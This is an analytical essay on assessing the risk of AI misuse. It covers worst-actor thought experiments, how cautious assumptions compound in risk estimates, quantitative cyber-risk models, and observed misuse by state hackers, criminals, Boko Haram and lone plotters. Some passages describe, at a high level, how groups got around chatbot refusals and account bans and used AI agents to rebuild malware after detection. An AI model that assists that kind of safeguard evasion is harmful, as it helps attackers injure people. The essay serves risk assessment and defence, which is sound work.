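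Nobody has tested either list empirically. Both are easy to fit to past attacks, because almost any weapon that attackers have used was obtainable and at least somewhat reliable. Neither includes a way to weigh one criterion against another. To test the lists properly, researchers would score a range of weapons before looking at which ones terrorists chose, then check whether the scores predicted those choices better than price alone. Even a list that passed this test would describe typical terrorists, and it could still fail to predict the behaviour of a rare group that cares far more about mass death than about convenience.

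The lists suggest that terrorists will adopt chatbots, which are cheap, simple, multi-purpose and commercially available, and will use them mostly for ordinary work such as propaganda and research. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, who study terrorism and technology, wrote in July 2026 that terrorists are not technological pioneers in the usual sense but are "often capable adopters".

If AI made a very destructive weapon simple and reliable, the same criteria that explain why terrorists have mostly avoided biological weapons would predict that more of them would try to use it. An assessor therefore can't assume that the number of attempts will stay low just because it has been low so far.

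### Dangerous people who didn't fit the picture

The 2001 anthrax letters began to arrive within weeks of the 11 September attacks, with phrases such as "Death to America" and "Allah is great". President George W. Bush and his advisers took them as a sign that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction inside the United States. Vice President Dick Cheney began travelling with a full biohazard suit.

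The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher for the US government, had sent the anthrax letters alone. Ivins died in 2008, before any trial. The Justice Department said one possible motive was to revive support for an anthrax vaccine programme he had worked on.

If the FBI was right, the attacker already had most of what an outsider gains in a worst-actor scenario. A test of how much a chatbot helps novices would not have measured the risk he posed, because he needed no help. Closer supervision of people with access to dangerous materials might have done more. His case also weakens the idea that long training screens out anyone who would misuse it, although one scientist among many thousands can't show how often such people get through.

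Before 11 September, the same officials had made a different mistake. In the spring and summer of 2001, the CIA sent senior members of the administration a stream of classified warnings that al-Qaeda was planning a large attack. Many of the officials were more concerned about hostile states such as Iraq, and did not believe a group without a state could be a threat of that size. A state with an army and a history of weapons programmes seemed the worse actor, but al-Qaeda had the intent and a workable plan that didn't need an advanced weapon.

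Villain bias can therefore make an estimate too low as well as too high. An assessor who pictures a foreign government may overlook a small group, and one who pictures a religious extremist may overlook a colleague. Asking for the worst actor makes such oversights more likely because it invites a single answer. Assessors are less likely to miss a real threat if they consider several kinds of attacker, including people with legitimate access.

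### Educated terrorists and falling barriers

There is a good case that the comparison with past attackers is too reassuring, partly because many terrorists are well educated. A 2006 study covered 79 people responsible for five major attacks on Western targets, from the 1993 World Trade Center bombing to the 2005 London bombings. All the masterminds had university degrees. More than half of the 79 had attended university, and more than half of those had studied science or a technical subject.

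The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog examined the education of 335 terrorists, including jihadists, right-wing extremists and leftists, for their book *Engineers of Jihad*. Engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had gone to university.

This is strong evidence against picturing terrorists as unable to follow technical instructions, but weaker evidence on whether they could make a biological weapon. An engineering degree doesn't include training in handling viruses, and the 2006 study's sample was people behind major attacks, who are probably more capable than terrorists in general. Those attackers also used bombs and hijacked aircraft, so their education did not lead them to exotic weapons. Still, an engineer may be much better than an average person at finding errors in a chatbot's answers and working through a long project.

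The second part of the case is that AI may lower the barriers that caused past failures. An American terrorism analyst who made this argument in September 2026 accepted that officials had exaggerated the danger after 2001, but thought AI and synthetic biology had changed the situation. In August 2026 Stanford scientists announced that they had designed 16 new viruses with AI and made them. Those viruses don't cause disease and may be useful for killing harmful bacteria, but they show that scientists no longer have to start with a natural virus to design a new one.

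Chatbots may lower the knowledge barrier too. In research published in July 2026, the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave what the researchers considered real assistance with making such a weapon or planning an attack. The advice is worrying, though someone would still have to carry it out.

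How much these changes matter depends on which barriers stopped earlier groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has to overcome three separate barriers (knowledge, production and delivery) and has a 10% chance of getting past each. Its chance of overcoming all three is 0.1%. If AI removes the knowledge barrier, the chance rises to 1%, and 99% of attempts still fail. If AI also removes the production barrier, the chance rises to 10%, and an analyst can infer very little from the failures of earlier groups that faced all three barriers.

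Aum had scientists, which suggests that it lacked more than formal knowledge. We can't tell from the historical record whether patient, expert advice at every step would have fixed the sect's problems, because no earlier group had such an adviser. AI could plausibly help a great deal with troubleshooting and much less with obtaining materials, keeping a secret or holding an unstable organization together.

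Another point in the September 2026 argument is that the warnings about AI come from industry leaders, while politicians led the alarm over weapons of mass destruction after 2001. Industry leaders know more than most people about what their models can do. But they have no special knowledge of how many people want to carry out an attack, and they have commercial reasons to present their products as powerful. Their warnings should therefore count for more in an estimate of capability than of intent.

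The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1962 that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Real attackers' record of failure is still the best starting point for an estimate, and evidence about AI can then raise that estimate.

### Malevolent people with power

Focusing on terrorists may also lead assessors to neglect people who already have power. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that leaders with extremely manipulative, callous or sadistic personalities have contributed to some of the worst events in history, and gave Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples. These leaders killed millions without a new kind of weapon, because they controlled armies, police forces and whole economies. If AI made it easier to control a population or replaced officials who might refuse orders, it could help such a leader more than it helped a terrorist.

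The risk of a malevolent person controlling advanced AI is hard to estimate. Historians can identify malevolent leaders after the fact, but personality is only one cause of dictatorship, and nobody has a reliable way to screen everyone who might gain power. Jim Buhler argues that the usual work on governing AI doesn't necessarily address this risk, and that the risk may be large enough to deserve separate attention.

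Two researchers who took up Buhler's argument proposed judging how dangerous an actor is by its preferences, its willingness to act on them, and its resources. The main point they add to the usual split between intent and capability is that dangerous preferences need not look evil. A leader who wants to reduce crime could impose extreme surveillance, and one who cares too much about winning elections could manipulate a whole society. Of the three factors, resources can change fastest, because an extremist group could gain a rich backer or steal a powerful model almost overnight.

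The two researchers think existing proposals neglect four ways a dangerous actor might obtain an advanced AI system. They rank these routes by intuition and give no probabilities. A spy could infiltrate the developer, or an employee could become radicalized and pass the model to others. A group could release a powerful model openly because it wants everyone to benefit, or an employee could leak one out of concern about the concentration of corporate power. In the last two cases, the person who makes the harm possible does not want to hurt anyone, so a search for the person with the worst intentions would miss them.

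## How cautious assumptions multiply in a risk estimate

Analysts who don't know how many attackers there are or how capable they are often choose a pessimistic figure to be safe. One such choice may not matter much. But analysts estimate the risk of deliberate misuse by multiplying four uncertain numbers (actors, attempts, chance of success and harm per success), and if they choose a pessimistic value for each, the result is far more pessimistic than any single choice.

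### Four cautious choices at once

In the payments example, 200 ordinary criminals caused an expected $20 million of harm a year. Suppose the analyst treats each figure behind that total as a median, which is as likely to be too low as too high. The analyst also thinks there is a 5% chance that each true value is more than three times its median, which makes three times the median the 95th percentile. These numbers are also invented.

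| Factor | Median | Cautious value (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 200 | 600 |
| Attempts per criminal per year | 5 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 6% |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $3 million |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $1.62 billion |

If the four uncertainties are independent, the total has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being too low, even though each cautious value has a 1 in 20 chance.

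The derivation treats each factor as lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. This is a common choice for quantities that could be several times too high or too low, but it is only approximate for a chance of success, which can't exceed 100%. Suppose the logarithms of n factors all have the same standard deviation, σ. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so choosing the 95th percentile instead of the median for all n factors raises the logarithm of the total by 1.645nσ.

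The uncertainty in the total grows more slowly, because a high value for one factor often comes with a low value for another. For independent quantities, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. The logarithm of the total therefore has a variance of nσ² and a standard deviation of σ√n. Dividing the rise by this standard deviation gives:

Standard deviations above the median = 1.645nσ / (σ√n) = 1.645√n

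For four factors, this is 3.29 standard deviations, or about the 99.95th percentile. Two factors give the 99th percentile and five give the 99.99th. Because σ cancels out, the percentile is the same whether the cautious values are three times the median or a hundred times. In the payments example, the true 95th percentile of the total is $180 million, so an analyst who wanted a 1 in 20 chance of being too low has produced an estimate nine times too high.

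The result is weaker when the factors are correlated. For example, if AI is more useful to criminals than the analyst thought, more of them may try, and each may try more often and succeed more often. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of every pair of factors, the cautious total falls to about the 98th percentile, and the true 95th percentile rises to about $650 million. If the factors moved together perfectly, the cautious total would be exactly the 95th percentile.

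Cautious totals can become even more extreme when factors move in opposite directions. For example, the most skilled attackers are usually the rarest. An analyst who took the highest value in each column of the original payments table would combine the criminals' numbers and persistence with the expert groups' skill and destructiveness. The total would be $500 billion a year, fifty times the figure for expert groups even when they are assumed to be common, and it would describe attackers who don't exist. Worst-actor thought experiments make this mistake more likely, because someone who pictures a brilliant attacker can easily picture the attacker as tireless and numerous too.

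### The dispute over cancer risks

American regulators argued about this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated cancer risks from chemicals. The agency's assessors often assumed factories ran at full capacity. To find the highest individual risk, they assumed somebody spent an entire life outdoors at the most polluted spot. From animal studies, they took results for the most sensitive strain and counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones. They then converted doses from animals to people by surface area instead of weight, which raised risk estimates based on mice about 13-fold.

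An assessor could defend many of these choices individually. But Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if a risk is the product of five independent factors, and assessors use twice the expected value for each, their estimate is 32 times too high. In one analysis of a dry-cleaning solvent, experts considered only two values for each of three factors, and the highest resulting estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Nobody could tell which estimate was best, but the EPA's standard procedure would have produced one at the top of the range. Officials deciding what to regulate usually saw only such an upper bound.

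Officials can rank risks incorrectly when some estimates contain more cautious assumptions than others, because this exaggerates some risks more than others. Suppose an AI developer estimates the risk of a biological attack with six cautious assumptions and the risk of fraud with two, and each assumption triples the result. The biological estimate is then 729 times too high and the fraud estimate nine times too high, so the biological risk looks 81 times larger relative to fraud than it should. The developer might spend its safety budget on the wrong problem, which is why Nichols and Zeckhauser think cautious estimates can make people less safe.

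Cautious assumptions can also override a decision about how cautious to be. The EPA had decided that, after a hazardous waste site was cleaned up, no more than 5 to 10% of the people potentially exposed should face a cancer risk above its goal. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argue that the agency's own guidance compounded cautious assumptions so much that it required far more protection than this. People can reasonably disagree about whether 5% is the right limit, but compounding can impose a much stricter one that nobody chose.

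The best defence of cautious estimates is *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* (1989), by the risk researcher Adam Finkel. He accepts that multiplying cautious values gives a result that is unlikely to be too low, but argues that unlikely values can still matter a great deal when they are very large. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, for example, a few very high readings pulled the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, up to about 10 picocuries per litre, which only about one home in five exceeded.

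The payments example has the same property. The probability-weighted average of the possible totals is about $49 million, so an analyst who used the median for every factor would report less than half the expected harm. The cautious total is still 33 times the average. Finkel's argument is much stronger when the uncertainty is very large. If the 95th percentile of a lognormal factor is more than about 220 times its median, the average is higher than the 95th percentile, so even the cautious value is too low. Uncertainty that wide could be realistic for the harm from an unprecedented attack, but hardly for all four factors.

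Finkel also points out that assessors have often left things out, such as the chemicals people inhale from hot water in the shower and differences in people's susceptibility to cancer. Caution in one part of an estimate may make up for omissions in another. One group of researchers looked at about two dozen substances with reliable data on both animals and people, and found that cautious methods predicted the human risk fairly well on average. Nobody can yet run a similar check on estimates of catastrophic AI misuse, so we can't tell whether the caution and the omissions cancel out.

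Finkel proposed replacing the single number with the whole range of possible values and a probability for each, so that officials could choose how cautious to be. The EPA had lowered its estimate of the cancer risk from methylene chloride, a solvent used to decaffeinate coffee, by a factor of nine. But an analysis of the full range suggested that if the agency wanted a 95th-percentile estimate, it might instead have raised the original figure by half.

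### A range for every factor

In 1996 the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell ranked ways of handling uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 5. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends this scale for AI. Level 0 identifies a hazard, level 1 describes the worst case, and level 2 gives a plausible upper bound. Worst-actor thought experiments usually stop at level 1 or 2. Level 3 gives a single best estimate, level 4 gives a curve showing the probability of every level of loss, and level 5 gives several such curves to show how much experts disagree.

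SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, has tried to reach the upper levels for cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They combined types of attacker, target and attack, then removed combinations that were unrealistic, historically rare, too similar to others or unlikely to benefit from AI. For each remaining scenario, they used a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics to list the steps an attacker would have to complete.

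They then estimated the baseline for each scenario using figures from police and government agencies, security companies, news reports and past cases. An expert reviewed each model. While developing the method, Murray and colleagues tested whether reviewers would simply accept the numbers they were given. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities they gave to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one person, and subtler errors might be harder to spot.

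The researchers then linked AI's abilities to the factors in the model using two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given step of the attack if it had full access to an AI that could do a given task but nothing harder.

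Nine cybersecurity experts answered such questions for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. For each factor and level of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. One scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different security experts.

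The researchers combined the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which others. Here, the chance of completing each step depends on the AI's benchmark score and on success at the previous step. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Many runs together produced a distribution of possible yearly harm.

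The simulation avoids the compounding problem because a draw with a very high number of attackers will usually have more ordinary values for the other factors. All four are extreme at once only as often as the experts' ranges imply. Using one expert at a time also keeps a pessimist's estimates together, which preserves some of the correlation between factors. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their networks leave out another link, which is that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers.

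### What the nine models showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected harm. The largest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs. Murray and colleagues found that no single factor dominated. AI might mostly attract more attackers in one scenario and mostly raise their chance of success in another, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. AI also did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The estimated harm was much higher still under the assumption that AI could complete every task in both benchmarks.

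The two exceptions were espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, where AI appeared to reduce the harm. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. Removing a long upper tail lowers the average even if the middle estimate stays the same, so part of the reduction may come from the method rather than from AI.

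The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about chances of success. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI's hypothetical abilities increased. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. More capability testing is unlikely to settle these disagreements, because it reveals little about how many people will attack.

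The simulated experts were a poor substitute for human experts on these questions. In the one scenario both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the total increase in harm were in some cases more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, and eight of the nine models rely on the simulated experts.

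The models also contain some worst-case assumptions. Every attacker in a scenario uses AI and has full access to its abilities, and defenders don't improve their defences in response. If two such assumptions each doubled the estimate of added harm, together they would quadruple it, however carefully the researchers handled the other factors. But the experts' ranges described uncertainty about average harm, which probably gives too little weight to rare catastrophes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge these limits and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, though they think the models can help people compare risks and set priorities.

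They still argue for publishing the numbers because precise estimates make disagreements easier to find. Two experts may both say that AI increases risk "significantly" while one means 20% and the other means tenfold. Numbers can also turn out to be clearly wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures barely change, its makers have to find out why. This works well for ransomware, which happens constantly, but there is almost no chance to check a prediction that an attack will happen once in a thousand years.

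### Harms missing from the list

A more basic objection to these methods is that analysts can assign probabilities only to harms they have thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with new medicines. Regulators may not know how often a drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to look for it. Some of the worst outcomes of advanced AI may be ones nobody has imagined. People also tend to assume that future disasters will resemble past ones, which the paper calls the "Lucretius problem". SaferAI's choice of scenarios has this weakness because it favours attacks that are already common.

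Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate each one's likelihood and cost. The US government already makes insurers do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive bomb at a specific street corner in Atlanta, with the time of day and wind direction specified.

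This proposal would limit worst-actor thought experiments to finding dangers. Separating the writers from the underwriters should help, because the writers have no reason to defend a probability. But the underwriters would still read the stories, and vivid details could raise their estimates. Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model, not an experiment, so it is unclear how well real underwriters would resist this effect.

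Another response is to use less precise numbers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and adding a buffer for unforeseen dangers. When there is little data, bands reflect the uncertainty better than a figure such as 3.7%. But cautious assumptions still compound. An assessor who rounds up to the top of a tenfold band for both likelihood and severity can overstate the risk by a factor of up to 100, even before adding the buffer.

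### Fixed tests alongside probabilities

Touzet and colleagues reviewed five industries with a long record of managing catastrophic risks (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) and found that all of them combine probabilities with fixed tests.

Nuclear regulators require designers to show that a reactor can survive certain severe accidents, however unlikely. For example, the emergency cooling must prevent damage to the core even if the cooling system suddenly breaks open and the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. The reactor either passes or fails, and no one has to estimate how often such an accident would happen.

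These tests can miss accidents that don't fit the list. In 1979, several equipment failures and human errors combined to cause the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, a kind of sequence that fixed tests were poor at predicting. Four years earlier, an American study had introduced a different approach, mapping many possible sequences of failures and estimating the probability of each. The accident led the industry to use this approach much more widely, but regulators also kept the fixed tests.

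Aviation regulators made a similar choice. They limit how often catastrophic failures may occur, but also require that an airliner can still climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. The US Navy relies even more on fixed requirements. Its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, does not accept probability estimates as evidence for certification because nobody can verify them.

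Worst-case assumptions cause far fewer problems in such tests than in the EPA's cancer estimates. The nuclear test assumes a severe accident and one further failure, rather than every failure at once, and regulators disclose how much pessimism they have included. The result also describes the reactor's design, so nobody has to multiply it by anything or treat it as the expected harm.

Touzet and colleagues want a similar mix for AI, including firm guarantees against the most severe harms, whose probability they think must be zero. No test in the industries they reviewed proves that a harm has zero probability. Passing the test for a reactor shows only that it can survive the accidents on the list. AI developers would also struggle to write such a list, as Touzet and colleagues acknowledge, because people use the same model for many purposes and nobody can predict everything it might do.

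OpenAI's exercise with gpt-oss was close to a fixed test, but its researchers couldn't calculate the result the way nuclear engineers use the laws of physics to calculate how hot fuel will get. They could only try to make the model more dangerous and see how far they got.

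## What observed misuse of AI shows about attackers

OpenAI's researchers played the attacker themselves because gpt-oss had no outside users yet. Other models have been available for years, and real attackers have used them. What those attackers did can correct an assessor's assumptions in ways that no test before release can, although nobody sees all of their activity.

### From possible to observed

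*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the evidence about a malicious use of AI into three stages. Plausibility is whether anyone could use a system for that purpose, even once. Performance is how well the system does the job, including its cost, its reliability and its advantage over other tools. Observed use is whether people actually use a system that way.

A worst-actor thought experiment belongs at the start of this sequence. It can suggest a harm to look for, a step that Goldstein and Sastry place before the first stage, and it gives testers an attacker to imitate when they check whether the harm is plausible. Trials with novices and most of the gpt-oss exercise measured performance. Because the thought experiment begins with someone who has decided to attack, it assumes the third stage.

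People can easily mistake evidence from one stage for evidence from the next. In June 2023, researchers described an exercise in which a chatbot suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Politicians and the press took notice. But as Goldstein and Sastry point out, the exercise did not test whether the students could have learned as much from a search engine, and later studies that made such comparisons had less clear results.

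Performance tests also have limits. In one experiment, researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only slightly less often, so someone could plausibly use AI to fake public opinion, but the experiment could not show whether anyone would. To learn how a real propaganda agency would use a new model, researchers would have to give the agency the model, which would be unethical.

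For observed use, Goldstein and Sastry recommend asking what people use the system for, who they are, and how often they use it. Analysts have correctly expected misuse of a technology before but been badly wrong about who would misuse it and for what. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing the source code for encryption would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. That did not happen, but criminals used encryption to hide what they were doing.

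### States, criminals and students

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state hackers, financial criminals, spyware companies, state propaganda institutions and political activists. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), some cases had ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic also accused Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, though few people who imagine a worst actor would think of a business competitor.

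The Russian case most closely resembles the well-resourced expert in many threat models. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the group behind it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking operation tied to the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. It used AI to research targets, run phishing campaigns and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also monitored whether security software had detected the group's malware, and rebuilt the malware when it was detected.

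Because these hackers were already skilled, much of what they gained from AI was speed. Defenders normally slow attackers down each time they learn to recognize a tool, since someone then has to write a new one. If an AI agent does the rewriting, attackers can make many more attempts. A test of the hardest problem a model can solve would miss most of that advantage.

The criminals wanted money. Anthropic suspects that several were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One affiliate collected login tokens for more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies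 they were extorting. Someone intent on destruction would be unlikely to do this, but the group's victims included an airline with tens of millions of passenger records.

Anthropic concludes that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. CyberScoop (2026) adds that in one of the cases, Chinese undergraduates ran an operation to develop ways of exploiting software flaws. Two years earlier, Magic had imagined a talented computer science undergraduate as the attacker in its safety policy, without evidence that such attackers existed. They do seem to exist, but this doesn't show that they could break critical infrastructure, the harm Magic had in mind.

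In a separate analysis, Anthropic (2026) examined 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for misuse related to hacking. About 560 of them had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to a law firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic found that "orchestration", roughly how well attackers coordinated AI across the steps of an attack, separated high-risk from low-risk attackers, and that technical skill no longer did. This complicates safety policies that sort attackers into novices and experts, because a novice who is good at directing AI agents may now belong with the experts, at least for hacking.

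Cybercrime as a whole seems to have changed less than these cases suggest. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, which draws on research into criminals as well as terrorists, reports that cybercriminals' adoption of generative AI has not yet significantly disrupted the cybercrime ecosystem. Anthropic, however, writes that this kind of crime has grown in scale and severity. Both could be right, because a few very effective groups can do great damage while most criminals work much as before. Anthropic also says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found.

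### The biology cases

The evidence on biological weapons is much harder to interpret. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude to help write a grant application. The proposed research would have changed how the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, but the company acknowledged that such work could lead to better vaccines as well as a more dangerous virus.

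Grant applicants have to describe their project to funders, which a terrorist would probably want to avoid, though a state weapons programme might have less reason to. The request is therefore evidence that people want AI's help with risky biology, but only weak evidence that anyone wants to cause an epidemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) argues that the debate is no longer about whether anyone would try to misuse AI. This is plainly true of hacking, but for biology it depends on what the researchers in these cases intended, which Anthropic's account leaves open.

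Anthropic said that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it can no longer give that assurance for current models. Apart from one case of illicit copying, it found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in the period its report covers. This may be because those models have stronger safeguards, because access to them was limited, or because Anthropic failed to notice some misuse.

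### What Boko Haram used AI for

In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a study of how an armed group uses AI. In summer 2025 and early 2026, she conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*).

The former members named six AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. They said both of the group's main factions had used AI to identify captured military equipment, repair weapons, improve explosives and plan attacks, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Commanders also used AI after attacks to work out what had gone wrong. One former fighter described an attack in which the group sent 200 men and lost 60, and said AI had helped the group learn that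 20 men were sometimes enough.

Both factions had set up specialist units to query the AI systems and turn the answers into advice for commanders. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. Foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and 30 to 50 people attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops and taught commanders how to get around refusals. When a company blocked an account, users moved to another.

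Most tests of safeguards model the attacker as one person working alone, but Boko Haram had a unit that helped its members use AI. Members who knew little about AI could learn from people who knew more, so the group was neither a novice nor an expert in the usual sense. A safeguard that stops a frustrated individual may not stop a unit that can keep several subscriptions and ask an outside trainer for advice.

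Juelich found no chemical or biological weapons programme that relied on AI. Some former members said they were open to weapons that could cause mass casualties, but the uses they described were conventional. She did not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. She did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or test whether the same methods would get past the latest safeguards.

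The interviews are good evidence that the factions used AI in an organized way, because former members of two rival factions gave similar accounts. They are weaker evidence that AI caused the improvements, because the foreign trainers presumably knew a lot about bombs and tactics, and a former fighter might credit the chatbot with something a trainer taught him. The 57 interviews also came from only 27 people, who may forget or exaggerate.

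Some later accounts overstate Juelich's findings. ADF Magazine quotes her as writing that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards". *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from ICCT, a counterterrorism think tank in The Hague, describes her research as showing how easily terrorist groups can bypass "all guardrails". An assessor who read only the ICCT account might conclude that safeguards are useless.

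DW reports that researchers believe JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, has used AI to help modify drones. In messaging channels, supporters of Islamic State and of right-wing extremist groups have exchanged prompts and shared the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

### Lone attackers with chatbots

By ICCT's count, extremists in Europe and North America have used generative AI in at least eleven plots since the start of 2025. In late August 2026, for example, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack and alleged that the suspect may have used AI to plan it. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* reports that, according to the charge sheet for the November 2025 bombing in Delhi, the main accused had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive device.

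These cases don't show how much AI contributed to the plots. As chatbots become more common, more plotters will use them even if the help makes no difference, just as many now use smartphones. To measure AI's contribution, researchers would have to compare plots that involved AI with similar ones that didn't, and see whether the ones with AI got further or did more harm. Eleven cases are too few for that, and police may have stopped some of the plots because a chatbot had left a record, which would skew the comparison.

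An older British case suggests that chatbots might also influence an attacker's intent, which capability tests don't measure. On Christmas Day 2021, police at Windsor Castle arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow. He had discussed his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. He needed no technical help with a crossbow, so if the chatbot mattered, it did so by affecting his intent.

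### Rare catastrophes and ordinary help

Some researchers emphasize that the most feared uses of AI remain rare. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a CSIS brief by Byman and Subrahmanian, finds that recent cases show gains in efficiency, not new capabilities, and that evidence for AI-designed attack methods is scarce. Using a chatbot can also be dangerous for a terrorist, because it may alert the authorities or leave evidence. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI's effects to be cumulative rather than revolutionary. Terrorists already have weapons that work. Guns and a few kinds of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

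Juelich and ICCT emphasize that operational use is spreading, and on this narrower point they have the better evidence. The view that jihadists were slow to use AI, and used it mainly for propaganda, rested largely on what researchers could see online. Anyone who studied only public material would have found mostly propaganda whatever the group was doing in private, because groups publish their propaganda but not a commander's questions about a failed attack.

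The two views mostly concern different harms, and an assessor can accept both. Terrorists are getting practical help with familiar kinds of attack, but there is no public case of AI enabling a terrorist to kill thousands of people. Byman and Subrahmanian themselves note that small improvements matter when a capable group already carries out many attacks, which describes Boko Haram well. Breaking Defense (2026) published a call for AI companies to give conventional threats about as much weight as CBRN weapons.

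In 2024, Goldstein and Sastry described a hypothetical case in which researchers worry that terrorists will use a chatbot to invent a chemical weapon, but the terrorists use it to organize an ordinary attack. Boko Haram's use of AI looks a lot like that. That could change, because an organization that already has trained staff, paid accounts and a way around refusals could start asking about chemical weapons with little extra effort, though it would still have to make and deliver one.

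### What investigators miss

Each source of evidence misses some kinds of attacker.

| Source | Attackers it can reveal | Attackers it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's monitoring | People who use that company's models | Users of other models, and users who hide their purpose well |
| Interviews with former members | Organized groups that people leave | Lone attackers, and groups whose members stay silent |
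| Police and court records | People whom the authorities identify | People whom nobody suspects, or whose use of AI nobody checks |

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company finds misuse through its own detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. None of these shows it everything people do with rival products. Open-weight models leave a larger gap. According to CSIS, the website Hugging Face offered 368,944 text-generation models for download on 26 May 2026. People who run these models on their own computers need no account, so developers can't ban or count them.

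Careless attackers are also easier to catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 careless people and 100 careful ones misuse a chatbot, and the company catches half of the careless ones and 2% of the careful ones. It then bans 502 accounts, of which only two belong to careful attackers. Careful people make up 9% of the attackers but 0.4% of the bans. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates was careless enough to expose the address of a server used in the operation. But Anthropic also found the Russian group, which was far more professional, so companies don't catch only amateurs.

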